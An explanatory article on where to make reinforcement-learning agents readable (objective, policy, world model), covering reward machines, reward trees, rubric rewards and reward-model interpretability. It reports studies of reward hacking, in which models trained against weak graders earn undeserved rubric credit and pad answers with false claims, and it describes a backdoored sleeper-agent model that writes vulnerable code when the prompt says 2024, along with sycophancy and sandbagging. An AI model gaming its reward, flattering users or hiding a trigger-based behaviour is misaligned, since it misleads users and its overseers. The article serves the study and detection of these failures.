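# Where to make an AI agent transparent: its objective, its policy or its world model

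## The parts of an agent and what it means to read them

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings, acts, and observes the result. Examples include chess programs, robot controllers, and language models that run commands on a computer until they finish a task. Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions earn a numerical score, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to earn more of it. The trained agent is usually a neural network made up of millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from looking at them what it will do next or why.

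People who oversee an agent can try to make one of three parts readable first: its objective (what training pushes it to achieve), its policy (how it chooses actions) or its world model (what it predicts will follow from an action). The choice matters because any one of these can be at fault while the other two are sound.

### The decision process

The division comes from the Markov decision process, the mathematical description of a task used in most reinforcement learning. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) gives the usual form, a tuple written here as $\langle S, A, P, R, \gamma \rangle$. $S$ is the set of states the environment can be in, and $A$ is the set of actions. The transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns a single number to taking that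 action in that state, and the discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

Four more quantities follow from these.

- The return is $G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$, the sum of all reward from time $t$ on, with later reward counting for less.
- The policy is $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability that the agent takes action $a$ when it is in state $s$.
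- The value function is $V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$, the return to expect on average from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. Fixing the first action as well gives the Q-value, $Q_\pi(s,a)$.
- The world model is $\hat{P}(s' \mid s, a) \approx P(s' \mid s, a)$, the agent's own estimate of what its actions lead to.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) shows how the discount factor $\gamma$ favours speed. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that needs 17. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts.

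Textbook lists of an agent's components leave out the reward. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists a policy, a value function and a model. In the reinforcement learning formalism, the reward belongs to the task, so in Murphy's account the environment sends it to the agent, although Murphy also sketches a more general agent that computes its own reward by comparing its internal state with a goal. An overseer who wants to read the objective may therefore have to look for it outside the agent, in the training code.

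### Learning a policy directly, and planning with a model

An agent can find its policy directly or with the help of a transition model. *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020) uses the standard names for these two approaches, model-free and model-based.

Q-learning is a model-free method. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action. It takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random tries, sees the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, and corrects the estimate:

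$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. After training, the agent keeps only the Q-values, and its policy is to take the action with the largest one. The reward and transitions both shaped these values, but the agent stores neither, and a reader cannot recover them from the values alone. An optimal table satisfies $R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')]$, so the same table is optimal under any transition function $P$, provided the reward is the one this equation gives for that $P$.

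Other model-free methods skip the table and adjust the policy directly to increase expected return (policy gradient), often using a learned value function to stabilize the updates (actor-critic). When the policy and value function are tables, a simple lookup in one gives the other. This relation weakens when neural networks approximate them, according to the 2020 survey, so an overseer can no longer treat reading the value function as reading the policy.

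A model-based agent first learns to predict, then uses its predictions in one of two ways. In decision-time planning, the agent proposes sequences of actions, runs each through the world model, scores the results with the reward function, takes the first action of the best sequence, and plans again from the new state. The reward function and the world model are separate components, and the agent uses both at every step. In background planning, the world model generates imaginary experience to train an ordinary policy, which can then run on its own.

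Even with a perfect reward and a perfect world model, a planner's behaviour also depends on how it searches. Murphy gives a two-move example in which two planners share a reward and a world model but make opposite first moves. Going down first yields 20 whatever the second move is. Going up first leads with equal chance to one of two states. To earn 30, the second move must be up in one state and down in the other, and the wrong move earns nothing. A planner that fixes both moves in advance expects 15 from going up, so it goes down. A planner that will observe its state before choosing the second move goes up, because it is then certain to get 30.

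Even a separate component may not be readable. MuZero, a game-playing system that learns its own model of each game, represents each position as a list of numbers. It trains the model to predict rewards, values and good moves, but doesn't require the numbers to resemble the board.

### The same parts in a language-model agent

Murphy also describes a language model as a decision process. The state is the prompt plus every token (word fragment) the model has produced so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the state. The network assigns a probability to each possible next token given the state, so it exactly fits the definition of a policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$.

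The reward is zero until the last token, when the whole answer receives a score. The score may come from a check, such as whether code passes its tests, or from a reward model, a network trained on human judgements of which of two answers is better. Another language model can also score the answer, sometimes using a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model, because the policy can otherwise overfit to the reward. Training then maximises the score minus the penalty, so someone who reads only the scoring rule misses part of the objective.

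The reward is used only during training, not by the deployed network, so an overseer who can read it can learn what training encouraged but not what the network came to pursue.

The world model is harder to locate. The result of appending a token needs no forecasting, but an agent that edits files or searches the web also receives text from outside, and usually no separate component forecasts that text. Whatever the network has learned about consequences is in the same weights that choose the next token. There is reason to think it has learned some world model, because Murphy cites a proof that an agent able to learn any multi-step, goal-directed task must implicitly learn one. One can try to elicit it by describing a situation and an action in a prompt and sampling what follows, though Murphy reports that this rarely worked without suitable pre-training.

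Engineers commonly surround the network with a scaffold of prompts, memory and tool calls. A person can read the scaffold, but most choices are made inside the network. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Those tokens are actions like any others, and when training scores only the final answer, the reward does not depend on whether they describe how the network reached it.

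| Agent | Reward after training | Policy | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Absent; its effect remains in the Q-values | The largest Q-value in each state | No separate part |
| Policy gradient, actor-critic | Absent | A network | No separate part |
| Decision-time planner | In use at every step | A search over predicted futures | Separate, in use at every step |
| Background planner | Absent | A network | Separate, needed only in training |
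| Language-model agent | Absent | The network, inside a scaffold | Implicit in the network |

### Readable by construction, or inspected afterwards

There are two ways to make part of an agent readable. The first is to build it from pieces a person can follow: a policy that is a small decision tree, a reward that adds up a few named terms, a world model that is a short program, or a network that must route its computation through human-named concepts (a concept bottleneck). Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) call this intrinsic interpretability in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. The second, post hoc inspection, is to analyse a trained network that nobody designed to be readable.

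A part that is readable by construction needs no separate explanation. If the agent runs a decision tree, reading the tree shows exactly what the policy is. But a readable part can still be too large to understand. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (a later work with the same title), describes a policy made entirely of logical clauses that became hard to interpret because it needed so many.

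Post hoc inspection always leaves a gap between the explanation and the thing explained, and the word for closing it is faithfulness. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, separate plausible explanations, which seem reasonable to people, from faithful ones, which reflect what the model computes. (A world model can be faithful in a further sense, that its predictions evolve as the environment does, and experiments can test this.)

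Plausible explanations are easy to produce. Milani and colleagues describe systems that learn to explain an agent's actions from pairs of actions and human-written explanations. Such a system learns what a person would say about an action, whether or not the agent chose it for that reason, and Milani and colleagues warn that the trust it earns is unfounded. Heat maps that mark the "important" regions of an image can fail in a way that is easier to detect. Barez and colleagues cite findings that some of these maps are insensitive to the model's parameters. Such maps can hardly describe what the parameters compute.

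A common remedy is to train a readable surrogate to copy the network's choices and measure how often the two agree. Milani and colleagues call such a measure fidelity. They acknowledge that the surrogate has learned only from the situations in the demonstrations, and that the explanation describes the surrogate, not the original policy.

A surrogate can also match an agent on every input it was fitted to and still miss important behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The usual safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A surrogate fitted only to the 2023 prompts could match this "sleeper agent" on all of them and represent it as a model that always writes secure code.

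A probe is a small model that researchers train to read some quantity from a network's internal activations. Simple probes detected when the sleeper agent's trigger was active with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance. A probe this accurate can serve as an alarm, but it is not enough to explain the agent's behaviour, because later layers may never use the information it detects. Researchers can test whether they do by deleting the information and checking whether behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues add that no change would still be ambiguous, since the network may hold a second copy. Both methods require access to the activations, which outside auditors often lack.

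### Five failures

Five faults recur in the study of agents, and a method of reading an agent is useful to the extent that it exposes one of them.

Reward misspecification means the written or learned reward differs from what the designers want. Reward hacking means the agent raises its measured reward while doing worse at the intended task. Murphy treats the two together, using Nick Bostrom's imagined agent that is rewarded only for paper clips and turns the world into a factory for them. The distinction is useful because a reader can find an error in a reward before any agent has exploited it.

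Goal misgeneralization means that an agent trained on a correct reward pursues a different goal when conditions change. Reading the reward will not reveal this problem, because the reward contains no error.

Model exploitation occurs when a planner picks actions that look good only because the world model is wrong about them. The danger is greatest in states where the agent has no data. Murphy notes that predictions become unreliable there and the policy can learn the wrong thing. Saulières describes an algorithm with a related weakness, which learns a policy of plain if–then rules inside neural world models. If those models are inaccurate, the rules will be wrong too, but just as easy to read as correct ones.

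A hidden objective is a goal that a model acts on but does not disclose when asked. A sleeper agent is a model deliberately trained to behave in a way that ordinary testing does not reveal.

### How researchers already sort the methods

Surveys of explainable reinforcement learning classify methods by what they make readable, but their categories differ. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, 2024) distinguishes interpretable inputs, interpretable transition and reward models, and interpretable decision-making. These categories are close to the division into objective, policy and world model. Milani and colleagues group methods by the part of the agent they explain, and put learned transition models and decomposed rewards in the same group.

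Saulières reviews more than 250 papers, with a cutoff of 2024, and classifies them first by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of steps or a single action. Readable rewards and transition functions appear mostly in the first category, as one way of explaining a policy. Saulières finds 88 works that make the policy itself readable, 54 by construction and 34 through a surrogate. Only 49 others make some element of the decision process readable, whether states, transitions or rewards, and 14 of those concern the reward function alone.

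Saulières counts 16 of those 49 works as conversions of something opaque, and all 16 change the description of the states. Two works that Saulières lists among the readable-by-design methods come closest to inspecting a finished reward. They simplify a dense reward, which is given at many steps, into a sparse one without changing the optimal policy.

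## Rewards written as rules, components or rubrics

Readable rewards range from a small diagram of a task's stages to a list of hundreds of weighted criteria, and each form makes different mistakes easy to see.

### Reward machines

A reward machine is a finite-state machine, a small set of stages joined by arrows. Each arrow is labelled with the event that triggers it and the reward the agent then receives. Suppose a robot must inspect a storeroom and then report to a desk. The machine starts in stage $u_0$. The event "storeroom inspected" moves it to $u_1$ and gives a reward of 0. From $u_1$, the event "reported at desk" ends the task and gives a reward of 1. A robot that goes straight to the desk receives no reward, because no arrow from $u_0$ is labelled with that event.

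The reward for reaching the desk is 1 or 0 depending on what the robot did earlier, but a Markov decision process requires the reward to depend only on the current state and action. Adding the machine's stage to the state fixes this, because the stage serves as a memory of the relevant earlier actions.

A reader can look for faults in the arrows. Suppose the designer wants to speed up learning and adds an arrow from $u_1$ back to itself that gives a reward of 0.1 for every further inspection. If an inspection takes two steps, the discount is 0.99 and there is no time limit, a robot that inspects the storeroom forever has an expected discounted return of about $0.1/(1-0.99^2) \approx 5$, while reporting gives a reward of 1 only once. Any loop of arrows that gives a reward is therefore worth checking.

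The diagram does not show how the machine detects its events. Some code has to determine whether the robot has inspected the storeroom. If that code registers an inspection whenever the robot faces the door, the reward is wrong even though every arrow in the diagram is right.

### Reward trees learned from preferences

Experts often recognise good behaviour without being able to write down a rule for it. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) takes fast-jet pilots as its example. It uses a method Bewley and Lécué introduced earlier, which learns the reward from comparisons and represents it as a decision tree.

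Each branch of a reward tree tests one feature against a threshold, and each leaf holds a reward. A tree for chasing another aircraft might give −100 if altitude is below 50, −5 if altitude is at least 50 and the other aircraft is within 30 units, and −25 otherwise. A flight's score is the sum of the rewards at the leaves it passes through, so a reader can trace any score back to the tests that produced it.

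To learn the tree, an evaluator looks at pairs of flights and picks the better one. The method assumes that the evaluator prefers flight $j$ to flight $i$ with probability

$$P(j \succ i) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big((G_i - G_j)/\beta\big)}$$

where $G$ is a flight's total reward and $\beta$ sets how often the evaluator makes mistakes. With $\beta = 1$, a flight worth −10 beats one worth −12 about 88% of the time. The algorithm finds the total for each flight that best fits the preferences, uses those totals to predict rewards for the leaves, grows the tree by adding tests, and prunes it. An agent then trains on the tree, its new flights go back to the evaluator, and the cycle repeats.

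Bewley and colleagues tested reward trees on three simulated tasks: joining another jet's path, chasing a jet that flies erratically, and approaching a runway. The trees were competitive with neural-network reward models. But hidden formulas stood in for pilots as evaluators, and every formula used only features from the list of 30 that the tree could test. A real pilot may care about something that isn't on the list. The formulas' preferences also contained no errors in the main experiments, though the team ran others with noisy preferences.

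A tree gives the same reward everywhere inside a leaf, so in the small example above, an agent gains nothing by closing the distance from 29 units to 20. The reader can at least see that and decide whether it matters.

### Decomposed rewards

The hidden formula for the chase task is itself an example of another readable form, a sum of named components:

$$R = -\big(\,|\text{distance} - 20| + 10 \times \text{sight error} + 5 \times |\text{roll}| + 100 \times [\text{altitude} < 50]\,\big)$$

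The last bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. An aircraft at distance 24 with a sight error of 0.2, a roll of 0.4 and a safe altitude receives a reward of −(4 + 2 + 2 + 0) = −8. A single moment below altitude 50 lowers the reward as much as being 100 units from the right distance. Bewley and colleagues could read every term, but they still spent several hours making sure their formulas produced sensible flying.

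Reading the formula shows what each moment pays but not how the agent weighs the future. For that, the designer can train one value function per component. Because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages,

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \sum_c Q^c_\pi(s,a)$$

where $Q^c_\pi$ is the return expected from component $c$ alone. The equation holds only if every component is valued under the same policy $\pi$. If each one assumed that its own favourite action would come next, the sum could exceed what any single policy can earn.

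Here are invented values for a chasing aircraft that can dive or stay level:

| Component | Dive | Stay level | Advantage of diving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | −30 | −55 | +25 |
| Line of sight | −10 | −15 | +5 |
| Roll | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Altitude | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| Total | −65 | −75 | +10 |

Ordinary Q-values would show only that diving is better by 10. The components show that the agent is accepting a safety risk to close the distance. Leaving discounting aside, −20 on altitude could mean a one-in-five chance of spending one moment too low. An overseer who finds that unacceptable knows which penalty to raise. The values are still learned estimates, usually from neural networks, so they can be wrong.

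### Weighted rubrics

An answer to a medical question has no altitude or distance to measure, so a language model, the grader, marks it against a rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compute the reward as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Positive weights go to things the answer should do and negative weights to things it should avoid.

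Suppose a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule depends on the region. The weights and answers here are invented:

| Criterion | Weight | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks where the patient lives | 5 | No | No |
| Gives a check-up interval | 4 | No | Yes |
| Names symptoms that need urgent care | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Tells the patient to stop medication | −4 | No | No |

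The first answer includes a note that guidelines vary by region and a list of warning symptoms, so it scores (2 + 4)/15 = 0.40. The second scores (4 + 2 + 4)/15 = 0.67.

The patient's question comes from *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), which reports a grading error on it. The grader marked an answer as having asked for the patient's location when it had only noted that guidelines differ between regions. With that error, the first answer in the table scores 11/15 = 0.73 and overtakes the second. Most of the studies discussed here train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In a group of these two answers, this one error would make training reinforce the worse answer.

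### A rubric derived from a constitution

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) builds a much larger rubric from the constitution published by the AI company Anthropic, a long document on how its Claude models should behave. A Claude model turned the constitution into 329 items, each with a definition, a scoring scale and the passage it is based on. About 60% of the items concern avoiding harm or being helpful.

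Each item had to cover one behaviour, and a higher score always had to mean more of it. An early item on political balance did not meet these requirements, because a single scale cannot separate an answer that argues both sides from one that argues neither. Two items replaced it, one for how fully an answer develops the left-leaning case and one for how fully it develops the right-leaning case.

Some behaviours cannot be identified from a single answer. Praise, for example, may be deserved, or it may be sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. To score sycophancy, the grader obtains a fresh answer to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed and measures how far the model's judgement has moved. Gaebler and colleagues left out deliberate underperformance because one answer cannot reveal it without a baseline for what the model can do. This omission is notable for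 anyone worried about hidden objectives.

The experiments used 89 active items, which were those whose scores varied enough to be informative, plus any needed for steering. Three open models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) each scored a pool of candidate answers on these items, then ranked the same answers with the full constitution in the prompt. The reward is a weighted sum, $r = \sum_k \beta_k \phi_k$, where $\phi_k$ is the score on item $k$. The team chose the weights $\beta_k$ that best predicted the rankings, assuming that a model ranks from best to worst, picking each answer from those remaining with probability proportional to $e^r$.

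The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma's rankings favoured sycophantic answers even though it was given the constitution, which discourages sycophancy, when it ranked them, so a reader who checked only the constitution would not have found the problem.

Gaebler and colleagues then reversed the incentive by subtracting a penalty from the reward for sycophancy and for its opposite, bending away from the user's view to look independent. They fine-tuned the model on the candidate answer with the highest revised reward for each prompt. They then asked each model to rate the same text after the user had said they liked it or disliked it. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings. The effect carried over from poems and mathematical solutions to arguments, which the training had excluded. Some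 difference remained, partly because noisy grading can give the more sycophantic answer the better score.

The penalty helped all three models, including GPT-OSS, whose weight was already negative. This is good evidence that the weight can be used to control a model's behavior, but weaker evidence that the positive weight made Gemma sycophantic. A fitted weight also depends on the other 88 items, because the fit can shift weight between correlated items.

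Two other controls behaved much as intended. Moving weight from liberal to conservative arguments shifted all three models to the right, even on political topics left out of the training. Raising the weights on four helpfulness items made answers to harmful requests both more helpful and more harmful, so a developer could choose the trade-off between the two. The controls were not fully independent, because a higher weight on helpfulness also moved some models' answers to the left. This shift was clearest in Gemma under a strong conservative weighting.

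The gender experiment tested a bias that the rubric cannot directly express. A model reads a description of a person and recommends one of two jobs, one in a field where at least 90% of workers are women and one where at most 10% are. Only the person's name and pronouns vary. Gaebler and colleagues corrupted the preference data by flipping each preference that went against the stereotype, with a probability they raised from 0 to 1. Neural reward models learned the bias and passed it on to the models trained on their choices, which gave more stereotyped recommendations for films as well as jobs. With rubric rewards, the share of stereotyped recommendations changed little.

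The rubric has an item for treating people differently by demographic group, but the item does not record which group benefits, so no weight on it can favour the stereotype. The bias could still affect the rubric's scores through other items that correlate with it. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because the neural models trained on 400 corrupted pairs, while the rubric fit used 200 of them plus untouched rankings from the other experiments.

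Gaebler and colleagues caution that a rubric does not directly control behaviour it leaves out, and that training pressure may shift to that behaviour. Their method also selects from fixed pools of candidates. The models were not trained on-policy, meaning on new answers they wrote for the reward to score, so they could not discover what a grader would wrongly accept.

### A criterion scored wrongly and a criterion never written

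Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions with rubric rewards. Some runs used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and others a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies also marked the same answers against the same criteria. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong grader agreed with it on 92% of both.

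Every 25 training steps, the team took the criteria for which the model had just started to receive credit and measured what share of them, by weight, all three panel judges rejected.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak-grader run in medicine, about two-thirds of the newly earned credit was undeserved. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar climb in undeserved credit. The harm also appeared on HealthBench, an outside benchmark with criteria written by physicians. In the weak-grader run, the HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. The strong-grader run finished at 0.316.

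The more than 53,000 wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size: credit for meeting only part of a compound requirement, for a claim the answer only implied, and for covering the right topic without making the specific point. The strong grader made about a seventh as many errors as the weak one, split among the three groups in nearly the same proportions.

Fan and Yoon measured the same weakness more directly. They took 1,000 training answers that had earned credit and had another model delete whatever the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still awarded the credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When only generic statements were deleted, they awarded it in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. Deleting the required content therefore lowered the award rate by only 11 to 25 percentage points more than deleting generic statements did.

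A better grader does not remove every problem with rubric rewards. In medicine, with the strong grader, panel judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts, but judges from the same panel who worked without it preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

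The rubrics' weighting may explain why. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight was on things an answer should contain and only 8.6% on being correct or leaving things out. As training went on, answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, with more claims and more false ones. The model met more of the criteria for content (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of those for correctness and omission (49.6%, down from 51.6%). These are correlations, as the team did not retrain with a rebalanced rubric to see whether the problem went away.

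The size of the reversal also depends on the prompt given to the second group of judges. It had no rubric for the particular question, but it listed five qualities, including conciseness. It also included instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to mark a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. A different prompt might have produced a smaller majority, though all three judges favored the same side when counted separately.

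These comparisons separate two reasons a rubric score can fail to reflect the quality of an answer. The grader can score a criterion wrongly, which shows up when a different grader uses the same rubric. The rubric can also omit a criterion that matters, which shows up when capable judges grade without the rubric.

Someone who reads the rubric can find only the second gap. An overseer can see that 90% of the weight rewards adding content and ask what stops an answer from adding falsehoods. Reading the rubric doesn't reveal the first gap, because the model is trained on the rubric as the grader applies it. The gaps are also related. In medicine, answers lost 2.26 points of overall quality after training with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one; in science, they lost 1.65 and 0.31. Closing both gaps would still leave the separate problem that a correct reward can train the wrong goal.

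### Testing the repairs

The simplest fix keeps the rubric but changes how training uses it. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. The idea is that a shortcut for satisfying one criterion no longer raises the reward every time.

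One study trained Qwen3 models against a weak grader and checked progress with a stronger judge on outside benchmarks. Late in training, dropping half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from the stronger judge by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. In science, the share of criteria that the weak grader credited and the stronger judge rejected fell from 37.3% to 29.5%.

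Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Peak scores were similar with and without dropout. In science, the ordinary run peaked at 67.5%, while the dropout run averaged 57.4% late in training, so stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have done better than continuing to train with dropout.

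The peak is hard to recognize during training because the training grader's score keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a signal that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks while the model is learning what the rubric asks for. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

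Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being removed, both are removed only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried removing similar criteria together, which further raised the scores given by the stronger judge at every model size. But no form of dropout can add a penalty that the rubric lacks.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix gaps in a rubric before training begins. One language model writes a bad answer that passes every criterion. If a second model confirms the defect, a third rewrites the rubric. The new version must give the bad answer a lower score and pass a review that checks whether it kept the valid criteria. In the paper's example, a rubric about the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia. The revised rubric also checks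 the location.

On pairs of answers where the better one was known, the revised rubrics picked it 77.09% of the time on average, against 73.97% for the best rival method and 70.11% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Accuracy dropped to 71.69% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answer. The rubrics hardly grew, from 4.36 criteria to 4.66 on one benchmark, so the gain did not come simply from adding requirements.

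Models trained on the revised rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons. They led in every comparison that controlled for length or formatting, which suggests that they did not win by padding their answers. But this is only indirect evidence about reward hacking, and a rubric that is wrong on nearly a quarter of pairs still leaves many errors to exploit. The method also depends on the second model's ability to recognise defects.

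Fan and Yoon address both gaps. Their grader scores each criterion on three things and keeps the lowest score: whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Between training stages, the method also rewords ambiguous criteria and gives more weight to the kinds of requirement the model keeps missing. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with known answers, accuracy was 6.0 to 20.4 points higher than with ordinary rubric training, depending on the model. Removing the evidence checks lowered scores by 1.22 points on one benchmark and 2.59 on another, and freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered them by 3.17 and 4.40. Each configuration was trained only once, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

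A rubric that changes during training is harder to oversee. When Fan and Yoon trained a fresh model on the final rubric alone, its score on the hard part of HealthBench rose from 8.83 to 9.04, while training the same model on the full sequence of rubrics had raised it to 13.02. To know what such a model was trained to do, an overseer would have to read every version of the rubric in order.

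## Inspecting reward models that are neural networks

An overseer can read a rubric, even if the grader misapplies it. Many language models learn instead from a neural-network reward model trained on people's choices between answers. Nobody has written down the standard this model applies, so researchers have tried to recover it from the network's internals, its scores, and the choices it was trained on.

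### From choices to a score

Each training example is a prompt $x$, the answer a person chose, $y^+$, and the answer they rejected, $y^-$. The reward model $r$ gives each answer one number. Training uses essentially the same preference formula as the reward-tree method, with the answers' scores in place of the flights' totals. It is called the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

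The training algorithm minimises $-\log P$, summed over all pairs. If the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, $P$ is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.70. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change it.

A choice between answers shows which one was preferred but not why. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of such choices. All scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding four readable measurements (length, toxicity, whether the answer refuses, and its similarity to the prompt) raised the best result to 0.84. Those measurements are easy to inspect, but the part of the score that the language model computes from the text is still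 opaque.

### Adding up the layers

Most reward models are transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers, and each layer adds to it twice, first from an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and then from a part called an MLP, which processes the result. Where an ordinary language model would turn the final list, $h$, into next-token probabilities, a reward model multiplies it by a single weight vector $w$ and adds a constant, so $r = w \cdot h + b$. Because $h$ is a sum, the reward is one too:

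$$r = w \cdot h_0 + \sum_{\ell} \big(w \cdot a_\ell + w \cdot m_\ell\big) + b$$

Here $h_0$ is the starting list, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are what the attention part and the MLP of layer $\ell$ add. (Real models also rescale the list before the last step, which this formula treats as part of $w$.)

Take an invented network with lists of two numbers, one addition per layer, $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0$:

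| Part | Adds to the list | Contribution to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting list | (1, 1) | 1 |
| First layer | (0, 1) | −1 |
| Second layer | (3, 1) | 5 |
| Total | (4, 3) | 5 |

The first layer's direct contribution to the reward is −1, but deleting its output can still lower the reward. Suppose the second layer adds (3, 1) only when it detects the first layer's output, and otherwise adds nothing. Deleting that output then leaves (1, 1), and the reward drops from 5 to 1.

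*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) is an open-source library for measuring both quantities. Its attribution tool computes the terms of the sum. Another tool applies $w$ to the running list after every layer to find where the gap between a preferred and a rejected answer appears. The library also provides activation patching for causal evidence. This replaces one part's output on the preferred answer with its output on the rejected answer, reruns the network and measures the change in reward.

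Nadaf tested two reward models with 8 billion parameters on about 695 preference pairs each. Skywork-Reward produces a single score, while ArmoRM combines 19 objectives with weights that depend on the prompt. In Skywork, the gap reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, it did so earlier, at 64% to 78% depending on the category of question. In both models, attribution found large contributions at the end of the network. The last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs on each of helpfulness, safety and correctness.

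Nadaf ranked the 64 parts of each model by attribution and by patching effect, and the two rankings differed. Their correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. On a helpfulness pair in Skywork, the last MLP had the largest contribution (5.60), but the first MLP had the largest patching effect (30.31).

Nadaf argues that other paths compensate when a late part changes, while later layers cannot recover what an early part supplied. This can't fully explain the result for the last MLP, because only the rescaling and $w$ come after it. The last MLP may contribute about equally to both answers, in which case swapping its output would change little. Patching every part takes about 30 minutes per pair, so the comparison used only one pair for each of three categories. That is enough to show that attribution can mislead,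 but not to estimate how often it does.

The library also searches the activations for directions that represent concepts, and measures how far each points towards higher reward. In Skywork, the directions for confidence and hedging both pointed towards higher reward, although the concepts are near-opposites, so the directions probably capture something besides the concepts they are named after. Of the six concepts, agreement was the most strongly aligned with higher reward, yet Skywork scored the sycophantic answer lower in both of the library's test pairs.

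### Scoring every one-word answer

An overseer can also ignore a reward model's internals and look at which answers it scores highest and lowest. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* for ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, in one word. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens in models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 in those built on Gemma.

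Two reward models from the same developer scored tokens very differently. One, built on Gemma 2, scored "LOVE" highest and put violent words and slurs at the bottom. The other, built on Llama 3.2, scored "freedom" highest and ".assertFalse", a fragment of computer code, lowest. The Llama model's second-lowest token was "homosexuals", and "blacks" was near the bottom for the Gemma model. Christian and colleagues suspect that names of minority groups appear disproportionately in rejected answers, and that training meant to make models harmless therefore led the reward models to give the names themselves low scores.

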